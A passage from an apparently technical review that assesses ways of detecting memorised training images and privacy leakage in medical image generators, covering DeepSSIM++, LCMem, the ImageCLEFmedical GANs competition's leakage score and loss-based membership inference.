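DeepSSIM++ is better at detecting copies than at classifying how close they are. It put only 69% of the exact duplicates in the right class. But if both kinds of duplicate count as copies, the reported figures imply a sensitivity of about 91% and a false-positive rate of 2.4% (3.3% for perturbed images).

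A false-positive rate of 2.4% per comparison would still flag practically every synthetic image in a search of all 2,195 training slices if the comparisons were independent. The true rate for ordinary pairs could be much lower, because many of the false flags may come from the lookalikes that FSIM selected, but the study does not separate these from the rest. Scardace and colleagues suggest using the score to screen synthetic images before release. They could have used the 388 real slices kept out of the generator's training to show how often such a screen wrongly rejects images of people who were not in the training data.

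An auditor could also combine the two scores, using DeepSSIM++ to pick the few training images closest to each synthetic one, then aligning those pairs and computing the real SSIM. The faster DeepSSIM++ would only need to include any copied training image among its picks, because the auditor would use the slower SSIM to decide which pairs are copies.

### Comparing whole scans, features and outlines

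*RELICT-NI*, by Aydin, Koch and colleagues, tests SSIM alongside other measures on three-dimensional scans. They trained a diffusion model on 774 head CTs of patients with bleeding in the brain, and a GAN on 1,782 MR angiographies, which show the arteries at the base of the brain. They compared synthetic and training scans at three levels:

- At the image level, they compared the scans point by point, using SSIM and two measures of average error.
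- At the feature level, they compared embeddings from a network trained on medical scans.
- At the segmentation level, a program outlined the bleeding or the arteries, and they measured how well the outlines matched.

For the first two levels, they did not use the distance to the closest training scan directly. They divided it by the average distance to the 50 closest:

ratio = distance to the closest scan / average distance to the 50 closest scans

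A synthetic scan of a very average head may be close to many training scans, so its ratio stays near 1. A copy is close to one training scan and far from the rest, so its ratio is near 0. The ratio is a sensible way to allow for lookalikes, which a fixed cut-off on SSIM does not do.

Two senior raters compared 50 synthetic CTs and 50 synthetic angiographies with their closest training scans, on a four-point scale from "certainly not a replica" to "certainly replica". They classed 45 of the CTs and five of the angiographies as replicas. For CT, every image-level and feature-level measure separated the replicas from the other scans perfectly at its best threshold. For angiography, the distance between artery outlines had the best balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity), at 0.80. The image-level and feature-level measures stayed below 0.72.

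Aydin and colleagues suggest that the angiographies resemble each other in the branching of the arteries, which the other levels capture poorly. That is plausible, but there were five replicas, so detecting one more raises balanced accuracy by 0.10, more than the gap between the levels. They also chose each best threshold on the same 50 scans they used to measure accuracy.

The labels are weaker here too. The raters initially agreed on 92% of the CTs and 82% of the angiographies, and two people who each picked 10% of the scans at random would also agree on 82%. The raters saw only the training scan with the smallest average error. This hardly mattered for CT, where all the measures chose the same closest scan in 47 of 50 cases, but for angiography the measures disagreed every time. A real replica found using the outlines would therefore be counted as a mistake if the raters never saw it.

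For CT, the researchers set a threshold of 0.25 on the feature-level ratio, midway between the highest ratio among replicas (0.11) and the lowest among non-replicas (0.39). It flagged 905 of 1,000 new synthetic scans as replicas, close to the 90% the raters had found. Nobody labelled the new scans, so this confirms the overall rate but not whether each flag was correct.

### New views and copied details

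SSIM can sometimes recognise a patient across different scans. In *DeepBrainPrint*, Puglisi, Barkhof and colleagues (2023) used it to search for other scans of the same person, taken at least 180 days apart. They compared aligned central slices, and the three best matches included the right person for 97% of the scans. When they simulated scans with different contrast, this fell to 77%. The same fluid can look dark in one type of MRI and bright in another, and the covariance then turns negative, as it did for the strip shifted by two pixels.

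Those searches still compared the same slice through the head. If a generator reproduced a training patient's brain from another angle, or a few centimetres higher up, the two images would show different structures at each position. DeepSSIM++ is not trained to give such a pair a high score, because its training target is the SSIM of two slices after rotation and shifting within the plane. A low score therefore cannot rule out a same-patient match.

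Averaging also hides small copies. The slices in the DeepSSIM++ study measure 112 by 136 pixels, so a lesion 12 pixels across covers about 1% of the image. Suppose a generator copies that lesion exactly into an otherwise new brain, and the rest of the slice has an average SSIM of 0.60. The copied lesion raises the average for the whole slice to about 0.604, far below the cut-off of 0.76, even if a doctor who knew the patient would recognise the lesion's unusual shape.

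Comparing outlines could find such a lesion because it ignores the rest of the head. But Aydin and colleagues' raters judged whole scans, so their results do not show how well this comparison would work. An auditor could test it by planting a distinctive lesion in one training scan, much as Dombrowski and Kainz planted a mark in a chest X-ray, and checking whether the score detects the same lesion in a different brain.

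## One detector for both copies and patients

SSIM and similar scores compare pictures, so they can miss a training patient who appears from a new angle. Patient-matching networks can recognise that patient but tend to fail on altered images. Even an auditor who uses both kinds of score might miss a blurry image of a training patient in a new posture. Dombrowski and colleagues built LCMem, the Latent Consistent Memorization Network, to catch all three cases with a single score. They published it in December 2025 and substantially changed both the detector and its test in the November 2026 version.

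### What a clean copy check leaves open

*Diagnostically Meaningful, Privacy-aware Synthetic Chest CT via Class-Conditional Latent Sampling* shows why copy detection alone is not enough. Its generator summarises each real CT slice as 512 numbers, then makes a new slice by changing those numbers slightly at random and turning them back into an image. The researchers compared 38,000 synthetic slices with 400,000 real ones, using pixel correlation and a standard copy detector called SSCD. Even the closest pairs differed visibly in the shape of the lungs and vessels, so they reported no direct copies.

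But each synthetic slice starts from one real patient's slice, and neither measure detects whether it still shows that patient. The researchers also discard a sample if its numbers are too close to those of a real slice. They set this limit at the 5th percentile of the distances between real slices and their nearest neighbours. Each patient has about 230 slices, so the nearest neighbour of most slices is probably the adjacent slice in the same scan. A synthetic slice could therefore pass even if it is closer to a patient's slice than the adjacent slice usually is. The researchers concede that they cannot rule out images that closely resemble specific patients.

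Synthetic faces are a clear example of such a leak. In *Not All Similarity Is Leakage*, Borsukiewicz, Boutros and colleagues (2026) measured whether synthetic faces are closer to real people than real people are to each other. On their scale, 50 means no closer and 100 means always closer. CemiFace, a dataset with 55 images of each invented person, included five copies of a real photograph per person. Without those copies, the individual images scored 49, which looks harmless. But when they averaged the embeddings of all the images of each invented person, the score was 89. The makers of CemiFace had used photographs of real people to guide their generator, so this kind of leak may be rarer in generators without such guidance.

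### Three tasks

Dombrowski and colleagues test whether a detector can match a training image x with three other images. Here x′ is a different image of the same patient, and a(·) is a corruption such as blur.

| Image compared with x | What a match would indicate |
|---|---|
| a(x), a degraded copy | Near-copy |
| x′, another image of the same patient | Same-patient match |
| a(x′), a degraded image of the same patient | Same-patient match in a poor image |

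The six corruptions are blur, noise, rotation, brightness, contrast and JPEG compression. The main results are for the harshest settings, which include rotating the image by 30 degrees and doubling its brightness. The images come from two chest X-ray collections (MIMIC-CXR and one from the US National Institutes of Health), a set of chest CT slices, a set of skin photographs and CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces.

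### A teacher and a student

LCMem works on compressed images, as latent diffusion models do, and accepts the formats of three common generators. Dombrowski and colleagues train it in two stages.

The first network, the teacher, is trained mainly to assign each training image to the right patient among all the training patients in that dataset. It uses ArcFace, a method from face recognition that gives each patient a reference point and pulls the embeddings of that patient's images towards it and away from other patients' reference points. Two further loss terms pull together the embeddings of paired images of the same patient and keep each image's embedding stable during training.

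The second network, the student, receives a rotated, blurred, noisy or compressed version of a training image and learns to reproduce the teacher's embedding of the clean original. Since that embedding identifies the patient, the altered image should also end up near the patient's other images. The student also learns to handle the noisy intermediate images that a diffusion model produces. It can compare a sample with 122,825 training images in 1.3 milliseconds, which is fast enough to check every generation step.

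On clean images from MIMIC-CXR, the average similarity was 0.97 for the same image in two compressed formats, about 0.60 for two images of the same patient and 0.04 for different patients. A very high score therefore suggests a copy. But damage can lower a copy's score, so an auditor cannot tell from a flag alone whether the match is a copy or another image of the same patient.

### A cut-off for the whole pool

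Dombrowski and colleagues set the cut-off as follows:

1. Take novel images, which are real images of people outside the training set.
2. Compare each one with the whole training set and keep its best score.
3. Set the cut-off so that 5% of the novel images reach it.
4. Report the share of true pairs that reach the same cut-off. This is the sensitivity, also called recall.

The cut-off comes from searching the same pool that the filter will search in use, which avoids the mismatch that inflated flag rates in earlier filters. It is also very strict because, by the pool-search formula, a 5% error rate for a search of all 91,843 MIMIC-CXR training images used here allows only about one false match in 1.8 million comparisons.

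Borsukiewicz and colleagues took a cut-off from a pair test, allowing one false match in a thousand pairs, and used it to search CASIA-WebFace, a collection of 494,000 photographs, for matches to images from five synthetic datasets. Practically every synthetic image matched someone in the collection, although the generators had never used it.

AUC does not measure performance at such a strict cut-off. On MIMIC-CXR, the contrastive network that found only 1.6% of same-patient pairs had an AUC of 0.993, while an ArcFace network with an AUC of 0.992 found 56.8%.

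An AUC of 0.993 means that, on average, 0.7% of strangers score higher than a true match, or about 640 in a pool of 91,843. If each true match scores below about 640 strangers, none reaches the cut-off. The AUC is the same if half of the true matches score above every stranger and the other half score below about 1,280, but then half of the matches can reach the cut-off.

Recall also falls as the training set grows. A larger set contains closer lookalikes and so needs a higher cut-off, but the scores of true matches hardly rise with the size of the set, according to evidence on faces cited in *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images*. Fewer true matches therefore reach the cut-off.

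### Copy detectors, patient networks and LCMem

Dombrowski and colleagues say they compare LCMem with 26 other methods, but their full table lists 25. The results below are averages over the five datasets. "Found" means recall at the 5% cut-off.

| Method | Patient labels in training | Degraded copies: AUC / found | Same patient: AUC / found | Degraded, same patient: AUC / found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
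| SSIM | No | 0.942 / 40.8% | 0.663 / 4.2% | 0.642 / 1.9% |
| pHash, a 64-bit image fingerprint | No | 0.945 / 56.9% | 0.620 / 0.9% | 0.606 / 0.6% |
| SSCD | No | 0.996 / 48.7% | 0.749 / 2.8% | 0.724 / 0.4% |
| SwAV, a general image network | No | 0.941 / 15.5% | 0.763 / 3.3% | 0.698 / 0.1% |
| Contrastive detector of Dar and colleagues, retrained | No | 0.723 / 1.1% | 0.708 / 0.5% | 0.587 / 0.0% |
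| Siamese network of Packhäuser and colleagues, retrained | Yes | 0.846 / 0.4% | 0.948 / 7.0% | 0.802 / 0.2% |
| Contrastive Siamese network, heavy augmentation | Yes | 0.908 / 5.3% | 0.970 / 5.0% | 0.871 / 0.4% |
| ArcFace, best version | Yes | 0.914 / 43.0% | 0.963 / 44.4% | 0.835 / 6.3% |
| LCMem teacher | Yes | 0.966 / 48.1% | 0.947 / 49.6% | 0.868 / 13.4% |
| LCMem student | Yes | 0.993 / 69.6% | 0.952 / 43.3% | 0.925 / 20.6% |

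Copy detectors are poor at recognising patients because they were designed for a different task. *A Self-Supervised Descriptor for Image Copy Detection* (Pizzi, Dutta Roy and colleagues, 2022) introduced SSCD to help online platforms recognise altered uploads of known images. It defines two images as copies only if both come from the same two-dimensional source. Like the detector of Dar and colleagues, SSCD learns contrastively, so its training would push apart the representations of even two X-rays of the same person.

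SSCD has the highest AUC for copies, but the much simpler pHash finds more of them at the cut-off. SSCD was trained on ordinary photographs, and it may give two strangers' X-rays such a high similarity score that the cut-off has to be very high. Pizzi and colleagues correct for lookalikes by subtracting an image's average similarity to its nearest neighbours in an unrelated background collection, so that only an unusually close match scores high. A hospital could use held-out scans as the background.

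No method trained without patient labels has an average AUC above 0.77 for recognising patients. Tian, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Towards All-in-One Medical Image Re-Identification*, also found that training on such labels improves recognition. They gave a network an X-ray from MIMIC-CXR and checked whether the image it ranked as most similar came from the same patient. CLIP, a general network trained on web images and their captions, was right 33.1% of the time before it was trained on patient identities and 94.2% of the time afterwards.

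Training on patient labels is not sufficient, however. All the Siamese networks trained this way have an AUC above 0.94 for recognising patients, but none finds more than 7.0% of same-patient pairs at the cut-off. ArcFace finds 44.4%, probably because its training compares each image with all the training patients at once, including the lookalikes that cause false matches in a search. A Siamese network learns from small samples of pairs, most of which are easy to tell apart.

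LCMem's main advantage is with degraded images. Its student model finds 69.6% of degraded copies, compared with 56.9% for pHash, and 20.6% of degraded images of the same patient, compared with 6.3% for ArcFace. On clean images of the same patient, it is no better than ArcFace.

The two-stage training seems to help. When Dombrowski and colleagues trained a basic ArcFace network directly on heavily altered images, its recall for clean same-patient pairs fell from 33.1% to 10.8%. The LCMem student lost much less recall, scoring 43.3% compared with the teacher's 49.6%. But Dombrowski and colleagues trained each model only once, so it is unclear whether LCMem avoids the inconsistency that Koeken and colleagues found between filters with different seeds.

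### Strong on X-rays, weak on skin

The averages hide large differences between datasets:

| Dataset | Degraded copies: LCMem student | SSCD | pHash | Same patient: LCMem student | Degraded, same patient: LCMem student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | 95.6% | 28.4% | 46.8% | 65.7% | 25.3% |
| NIH chest X-rays | 90.9% | 33.5% | 48.3% | 67.8% | 32.6% |
| Chest CT slices | 70.3% | 45.8% | 71.3% | 61.6% | 35.2% |
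| Celebrity faces | 88.7% | 97.3% | 67.1% | 19.9% | 9.7% |
| Skin photographs | 2.6% | 38.3% | 50.8% | 1.4% | 0.2% |

LCMem is clearly the best copy detector for chest X-rays, but an ordinary copy detector finds more copies in each of the other three datasets. On skin photographs, LCMem misses nearly everything. Two photographs of one patient's skin can show different moles, so a patient-matching network may have little to learn from them. Training it to give different moles the same embedding might also make it worse at recognising copies of a single photograph. An auditor of synthetic skin images would do better with pHash, and for CT, running a copy detector alongside LCMem seems sensible.

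### How an AUC of 0.996 fits with a recall of 20.6%

Dombrowski and colleagues also report that the teacher separates training identities from novel ones with an AUC of 0.996. That sounds incompatible with finding only 20.6% of degraded same-patient images, but the two figures describe different networks, people, images and measures:

| Network | Images | People | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | Clean | In the detector's training data | AUC of 0.996 in a pool search |
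| Teacher | Clean | New to the detector | AUC of 0.863 in a pool search |
| Student | Degraded | New to the detector | AUC of 0.729 in a pool search |
| Student | Degraded | New to the detector | 20.6% of pairs found at the 5% cut-off |

The two AUCs for new people are averages over the five datasets. Most of the drop from 0.996 to 0.863 comes from skin photographs, where the teacher scores 1.000 on the patients it was trained on but 0.442 on new ones, because it had memorised the training photographs without learning how to recognise a patient from skin.

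A hospital could train the detector on the same patients as the generator, so the detector would already have seen images of everyone it has to protect. This makes the results for new patients somewhat pessimistic. But the test with an AUC of 0.996 doesn't quite match this use either, because it uses real images from the detector's own training data, while a synthetic image of a training patient would be new to the detector. A better test would leave one image of each training patient out of the detector's training data, then use that image to search for the patient.

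A hospital could also accept more false alarms. When the student rejects 90% of novel images, it detects 98.3% of clean same-patient images and 85.4% of degraded ones, again for people in its training data. Discarding 90% of all images at random would also remove 90% of the matches, so these rates are less impressive than they look. For X-rays and faces, though, the student's recall was already close to its final level when it rejected only half of the novel images. At that setting, the hospital would need to generate two images for every one it kept.

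### No test on confirmed leaks

All these recall figures come from real images that the researchers deliberately corrupted. None of the six corruptions imitates the errors a generator may make, such as leaving out a vessel, redrawing part of an organ or copying one distinctive lesion into a new body.

Dombrowski and colleagues have applied LCMem to generators, but not to images confirmed as memorised. In the first version, they tried five ways of guiding a generator and flagged between 4.3% and 7.0% of its images. They note that these rates match the filter's false-positive rate, so the flags are not evidence of copying. In the current version, they test ordinary samples from a generator trained on the celebrity faces, as well as real images inverted through its sampler, a technique for making a generator reproduce a chosen image.

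A clean result would be most informative about copies of chest X-rays. Suppose a hospital checks 10,000 synthetic X-rays at the 5% cut-off, and the detector has the recall rates measured on MIMIC-CXR. If none of the images shows a training patient, the hospital should expect about 500 flags, give or take about 20 by chance. If 100 of the images are degraded copies, the expected number rises to about 590, which the hospital would probably notice. But if those 100 are degraded images of training patients in new postures, about 70 of them would go unflagged, and the expected number would rise only to about 524, which is hard to distinguish from chance.

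LCMem also does not address membership inference. Dombrowski and colleagues argue that such attacks require access to the model and the training data, which they assume an attacker lacks. However, attackers do have access to the model if a hospital shares its generator.

Other researchers cannot easily fill these gaps yet. Dombrowski and colleagues have released code for the first version but not the trained network, because it depends on Stable Diffusion 2, which is no longer publicly available. They may already have suitable test images of their own, because Dombrowski and Kainz's planted-mark experiments produced more than 200 synthetic chest X-rays that reproduced a marked original. Running LCMem on those images would show how many real leaks it detects.

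## A composite privacy score for lung CT images

The organisers of the ImageCLEFmedical GANs task attack each generator in four ways and average the results into one number, whereas LCMem is a single detector for several kinds of leak. The task is a yearly competition, begun in 2023, to test whether synthetic images carry "fingerprints" of the training images. It uses CT slices from a collection of about 8,000 patients with lung tuberculosis. ImageCLEF, the group behind the competition, suggested that if there are no fingerprints, generators could supply rich datasets "free of ethical and privacy regulations".

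*Overview of the ImageCLEFmedical 2026 GANs task* (Andrei, Constantin and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest edition. In one part, teams trained a generator on 10,000 slices from 149 patients, then submitted the generator and 5,000 synthetic slices. The organisers kept slices from other patients for comparison.

### Four attacks and their average

The organisers turn each attack into a leakage value between 0 and 1. For the first attack, they use embeddings from a general image network to find the training slice and the held-out slice closest to each synthetic slice:

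ℓ₁ = 1 − (average distance to the closest training slice) / (average distance to the closest held-out slice)

The second attack is membership inference from the released images alone. The organisers score each real slice by how close it is to its nearest synthetic slice, and compute the AUC for telling training slices from held-out ones:

ℓ₂ = (AUC − 0.5) / 0.5

The third value is patient coverage. The organisers average the embeddings of each training patient's slices and assign every synthetic slice to the patient whose average is most similar:

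ℓ₃ = (training patients with at least one synthetic slice) / 149

The fourth attack requires the generator. The organisers search for the input noise that makes it reproduce a given real slice as closely as possible. A generator that has memorised its training data should reproduce training slices with a smaller error than held-out slices:

ℓ₄ = 2 × (held-out error − training error) / held-out error

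The Privacy Preservation Score (PPS) is

PPS = 1 − (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + ℓ₃ + ℓ₄) / 4

A higher score is meant to indicate better privacy. The four values have equal weights but very different scales. ℓ₄ reaches 1 when the training error is half the held-out error, while ℓ₁ reaches 1 only if every synthetic slice is an exact copy. If 750 of the 5,000 synthetic slices are exact copies of patients' scans and the others are as far from the training slices as from the held-out ones, ℓ₁ is 0.15, which lowers the PPS by less than 0.04.

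Something similar may have happened in the competition. One generator had an ℓ₁ of only 0.146, although the organisers flagged 1,790 of its 5,000 slices as near-copies. Some of these flags may be false matches. Andrei and colleagues do not report the threshold, how often it flags real slices from other patients, or the number of held-out slices. If there were fewer than 10,000 held-out slices, the mismatch in pool sizes alone could raise ℓ₁ above zero.

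### The best score went to unrealistic images

Ten of the entries came from DS@GT ARC, a team at Georgia Tech. The team trained two versions of its generator, one for 300 passes through the data and the other for 100 (Regina, Arnaud and Cisneros, 2026, *DS@GT ARC*). For eight of the entries, it generated 20,000 slices and kept 5,000 that were varied and far from the training slices.

The table shows five of the twelve entries. A lower FID means more realistic images. The organisers computed it with a network trained on CT images, so the values are not comparable with FIDs from other studies.

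| Entry | FID | PPS | ℓ₁ | ℓ₂ (AUC) | ℓ₃ (patients covered) | ℓ₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| csmorgan, small GAN | 3.24 | 0.909 | 0.02 | 0.18 (0.59) | 0.16 (24) | 0.00 |
| Organisers' own GAN | 1.21 | 0.604 | 0.13 | 0.35 (0.68) | 0.91 (135) | 0.20 |
| DS@GT ARC, 100 passes | 0.33 | 0.549 | 0.09 | 0.38 (0.69) | 0.99 (148) | 0.34 |
| DS@GT ARC, 100 passes, best filter by FID | 0.26 | 0.492 | 0.08 | 0.35 (0.68) | 0.97 (145) | 0.63 |
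| DS@GT ARC, 300 passes | 0.34 | 0.358 | 0.15 | 0.59 (0.80) | 0.99 (148) | 0.84 |

The winner on privacy, a team from Morgan State University, limited its generator to prevent memorisation, and the resulting images do not show lung anatomy faithfully. DS@GT ARC's images were much more realistic, but its ten entries scored only between 0.358 and 0.549.

A generator that produced pure static would probably score better than all of them. Static would be about equally far from training and held-out slices, match only a few patients, and reproduce nobody's scan. Its PPS would be close to 1, so the score means little without a measure of image quality.

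Even when the images are realistic, the average can give very different generators the same score. An ideal generator that invents a new, realistic patient every time would have first, second and fourth leakage values of zero. But its varied output would probably match every training patient at least once, making coverage 1 and the PPS 0.75. A generator that outputs one real patient's slice 5,000 times would also have a PPS of about 0.75, although it exposes that patient's scan. Its ℓ₁ would be 1, but its coverage would be only 1/149, membership inference would fail for almost every other patient, and the generator would reproduce other training slices as badly as held-out ones.

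### What patient coverage measures

Coverage was at least 0.97 for all ten DS@GT ARC entries, which lowered each entry's PPS by about 0.25. Andrei and colleagues describe coverage as the dominant form of leakage. They note that the organisers' own GAN had a coverage of 0.906, 135 times the chance level of 0.0067.

But 0.0067 is 1/149, the probability that one randomly assigned slice goes to a particular patient. Coverage counts a patient if *any* of the 5,000 slices goes to them. If the assignment were random, the probability that a given patient received none would be

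(1 − 1/149)^5000 ≈ 2 × 10⁻¹⁵

The chance level for coverage is therefore practically 1. The organisers' GAN, which missed 14 patients, is below this level.

Real assignments are less even, since some patients look more typical than others. But even a patient who was assigned slices at a tenth of the average rate would be left out only about 3% of the time. Coverage also rises with the number of slices the organisers request. Random assignment would cover 63% of patients with 149 slices and 99.9% with 1,000.

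Coverage near 1 cannot by itself show identity leakage, because the method assigns every synthetic slice to some training patient, however poor the match. A generator that copied all 149 patients would have a coverage of 1, and one that invented 5,000 new people most likely would too. Low coverage does not rule out leakage either. The winning entry's slices matched only 24 patients, and a generator that made about 200 copies of each of 24 patients would have the same coverage.

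To check whether high coverage indicates leakage, the organisers could assign 5,000 real slices from held-out patients to the 149 training patients. If these slices also covered nearly all the training patients, the high values would not be evidence of leakage. A more sensitive test would add 149 held-out patients to the candidates and count how many synthetic slices were assigned to training patients. Without leakage, the share should be about half if the two groups are otherwise alike. A share of 70% would suggest that the synthetic slices resemble the training patients more closely than the held-out patients. Andrei and colleagues state that all four attacks use held-out patients as a control, but their formula for coverage includes no such comparison.

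They recognise much of the problem. They ask whether high coverage is a privacy failure or what to expect from a good generator, since its output should span the full range of anatomy in the training data. They also note that the synthetic slices were spread broadly across the patients, and warn that the measure may not separate variety from identity leakage when the training group is small. They plan to study this in future editions. However, the coverage figures don't support their conclusion that neither filtering nor private training stopped the generators from absorbing the patients' anatomical identities. The figures also don't support the similar interpretation by Regina and colleagues, who read the values as near-total leakage.

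The membership values are better evidence because they involve held-out patients. Converting them back with AUC = 0.5 + ℓ₂/2 gives an AUC of 0.80 for the generator trained for 300 passes, which means that a random training slice was closer to the synthetic data than a random held-out slice about 80% of the time. Even the winner's unrealistic images gave an AUC of 0.59. The organisers' own GAN had an AUC of 0.68, and they report that the attack on it identified 22.5% of training slices while wrongly flagging 5% of held-out ones.

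These AUCs may partly reflect whether the *patient*, rather than the specific slice, was in the training data. Regina and colleagues held out 1,986 of the 10,000 slices from training, but the organisers presumably still counted them as training slices. The teams received no patient identifiers, and each patient had about 67 slices on average, so most of the held-out slices probably came from patients whose other slices were used for training. The team's own comparison of synthetic, training and held-out slices could reveal copied slices, but this overlap would make it much less sensitive to copied patients.

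### Was the training differentially private?

Andrei and colleagues describe the DS@GT ARC entries that used the higher-scoring generator as differentially private, with a privacy budget of 5.64. The budget is a formal limit on how much one training record can affect the generator. They report that private training reduced several kinds of leakage and, surprisingly, improved image quality.

Regina and colleagues give identical scores for these entries but say they trained an ordinary generator, for 100 passes instead of 300. They mention differential privacy for the generator only as possible future work. The organisers' reference list gives an earlier title for their paper that includes the words "differentially private", which the published title omits. The team may have corrected its description after the organisers wrote theirs. Its version would also explain why image quality did not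 fall, as it usually does when private training adds noise. Until the two accounts are reconciled, these results should not be used to judge differential privacy.

Five entries used the same 100-pass generator, four of them with different filters. Filtering selects from finished images without changing the generator, so the fourth attack, inversion, should have given all five roughly the same score. Instead, ℓ₄ ranged from 0.341 without a filter to 0.814 with one of the filters. Andrei and colleagues suggest that this filter may favour images that are easier to invert, but the attack they describe reconstructs real slices and does not use the selected images. Regina and colleagues suspect that an extra network in the submitted files, used for filtering, affected the attack.

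Whatever the cause, this one value accounts for the whole difference in PPS between the best (0.549) and worst (0.433) of the five entries. It also means that the drop in ℓ₄ from 0.837 to 0.341 between the two unfiltered generators is only weak evidence that shorter training reduced memorisation. The first two attacks provide stronger evidence, since all five entries with the 100-pass generator had lower ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ values than any of the five with the 300-pass generator. Regina and colleagues caution that they did not design the two runs as a controlled comparison of training lengths.

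Another part of the 2026 competition tested a different kind of inversion, in which teams had to match synthetic images to the lists of random numbers from which a GAN had made them. One team matched all 10,000 correctly. Andrei and colleagues think this has privacy implications, because an attacker who recovers the numbers might use them in further attacks. But the numbers contain no patient data, and such matching could work just as well for a generator that had not memorised any patient's images.

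### Guessing which images were used

The longest-running part of the competition tests membership inference directly. Teams receive synthetic images and a set of real slices, and must decide which real slices were used to train the generator.

*Overview of ImageCLEFmedical GANs 2023 Task* (Andrei, Radzhabov and colleagues, 2023) reports 40 attempts by eight teams to identify which of 200 real slices had been used to train a diffusion model, using 10,000 images the model generated. Half of the slices had been used, so labelling every slice "used" would give an F1 of 0.667. The best attempt scored 0.802, which shows that identification was possible, but the next-best team scored only 0.666.

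The winners, Montenegro, Neto and colleagues (2023), used SSIM in *Evaluating Privacy on Synthetic Images Generated using GANs*. They labelled a real slice "used" if its similarity to any synthetic slice exceeded the highest similarity between any two real slices. This rule was right for 81% of the slices. In the development data, used and unused slices had almost the same average SSIM with synthetic slices (0.426 and 0.423), but their highest values differed more (0.739 and 0.644).

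The 2024 edition added a GAN and provided 4,000 real slices to classify for each of the two generators (Andrei, Radzhabov et al., 2024, *Overview of the 2024 ImageCLEFmedical GANs Task*). For 2025, the organisers used another GAN and changed the main measure from F1 to Cohen's kappa, on which guessing scores 0. When half the images are training images, kappa equals 2 × accuracy − 1.

The change was sensible. Zuo and Zhou (2025), in *Evaluating of the Privacy of Images Generated by ImageCLEFmedical GAN 2025*, took an F1 of 0.633 as a sign that their method could identify training images, but that attempt labelled most slices "used" and was right only 46.6% of the time (kappa −0.068). *Overview of ImageCLEFMedical 2025 GANs Task* (Andrei, Constantin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best kappa that year was 0.148, or 57.4% accuracy on 500 slices. That was the best of dozens of attempts,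 so some of its small advantage over guessing may be luck.

In 2026, no team did better than guessing. The teams had 6,400 labelled real slices for development and had to classify 2,140 others. Accuracy ranged from 46.0% to 49.7%, including the organisers' own attempt. Luck alone would typically move accuracy by about one percentage point, so the lowest results are surprisingly low. Those teams may have learned a pattern in the development data that was reversed in the test data, although having several slices from the same patient would also make the results more variable.

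One team from Shiv Nadar University reached a kappa of 0.91 in development, but its two official attempts scored −0.04 and −0.08. It had trained its networks only on labelled real slices, not the synthetic ones, so its high development score could not be evidence of leakage through the generator. The networks must have relied on some other difference between the two groups of real slices, and may also have benefited from having slices from the same patients in both the training and validation data. The organisers blame overfitting to quirks of the development data.

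### What failed attacks leave open

The organisers accept that the attacks may have failed either because the GAN left no detectable traces of individual images or because the attacks were too weak to find them. The competition cannot distinguish between these explanations. In *The search for better empirical privacy metrics*, Haney, Pujol and Ted contrast formal methods such as differential privacy, which limit the maximum risk, with empirical tests, which only estimate it. Although a successful attack proves that information has leaked, an attack may fail simply because it is a poor one.

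A failed attack is also evidence only about the generator that the teams attacked. In 2026, the organisers tried to identify training images by their distance to the nearest synthetic ones and were right 49.7% of the time. A similar method, which they used to compute ℓ₂, gave AUCs of up to 0.80 on other generators. The success in 2023 was also on a different generator, so the later failures do not show that membership inference has become harder in general.

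Synthetic images can also reveal something about a group of patients when attacks on individuals fail. In 2025, teams had to match each synthetic image to the set of real scans, out of five, used to train the diffusion model that produced it. The best two teams were right for about 99% of the images. If one set came from a particular clinic, linking an image to that set could reveal where the patients in the set were treated. The result does not expose any one patient, however, and the task may have been easy if the five sets differed in body region or scanner.

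Finally, accuracy over all images can miss serious leaks that affect only a few people. About 1,070 of the slices in the 2026 test were training images. Suppose the synthetic data had clearly exposed 1% of them, or about 11, and revealed nothing about the rest. A team that found all 11 and guessed the others would have an accuracy of about 50.3%, which is indistinguishable from chance. An auditor should therefore also report how many training images an attack identifies when it makes almost no false positives. The organisers partly did this by reporting a detection rate of 22.5% at a false-positive rate of 5%, but finding 11 exposed slices among 1,070 would require a much lower false-positive rate.

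## Scores from the model's own loss

An auditor who has the generator can test a real image without producing any synthetic ones. Loss-based scores measure how well the generator fits the image, and an unusually good fit suggests that the image was in the training set. This is a form of membership inference, and it can detect a training image even if the generator never outputs a copy of it.

### Why training images are easier to denoise

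To train a diffusion model, a researcher mixes a training image x₀ with random noise ε:

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

As the noise level t rises, ᾱ_t falls from 1 towards 0 and the image disappears into the noise. The network receives x_t and t and predicts the noise as ε̂. The *denoising loss* is its squared error:

loss(x₀, t) = average over ε of ‖ε − ε̂(x_t, t)‖²

Training lowers this error directly on the training images, but on held-out images only as far as the network has learned something general.

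*DIME* (Do and Alabi, 2026) starts from the ideal case, a network that fits a finite training set perfectly. When it removes noise, such a network outputs a weighted average of the training images, with the most weight on those closest to the noisy input. Suppose each image is a single pixel and the training set has two images, with brightness 40 and 60. The noise has a standard deviation of 3 and happens to add 2. The training image 40 becomes 42, which is so much closer to 40 than to 60 that the network outputs 40, with no error. A held-out image of 50 becomes 52, and the network outputs 59.8, an error of almost 10.

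The result reverses with heavy noise. At a standard deviation of 50, the network can hardly distinguish the two training images and outputs about 50 each time, which is right for the held-out image but wrong by 10 for the training image.

A network that reached this ideal could only reproduce its training images. Real generators stop short of it, but long training on few images moves them closer. The example also shows that the loss is an imperfect clue, because it depends on the noise level and because an image close to the average can be easy to denoise even if the network has never seen it. Some attacks therefore combine several noise levels, which makes the score less variable, according to *Membership and Dataset Inference Attacks on Large Audio Generative Models* (2025). Do and Alabi add a measure of how crowded the training images are around the candidate. On ordinary photographs,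 their attack needs as few as two queries to the model and can outperform older attacks that use 30.

### From a loss to a verdict

The simplest attack flags an image if its loss is below a threshold, which the auditor can set using held-out images. But a single threshold flags easy images first. A likelihood-ratio attack corrects for this by estimating what the loss of each image would be with and without that image in the training data:

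1. Train many *reference models* on similar data, half of them with the candidate image and half without it.
2. Compute the image's loss under each model and fit a normal distribution to each half.
3. Compute the image's loss under the generator being tested.
4. Divide the likelihood of that loss under the "with" distribution by its likelihood under the "without" distribution, and flag the image if the ratio is high enough.

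Take two X-rays and a standard deviation of 0.004 in every case:

| X-ray | Average loss without it in training | Average loss with it in training | Loss under the tested generator | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual | 0.050 | 0.040 | 0.041 | 12 |
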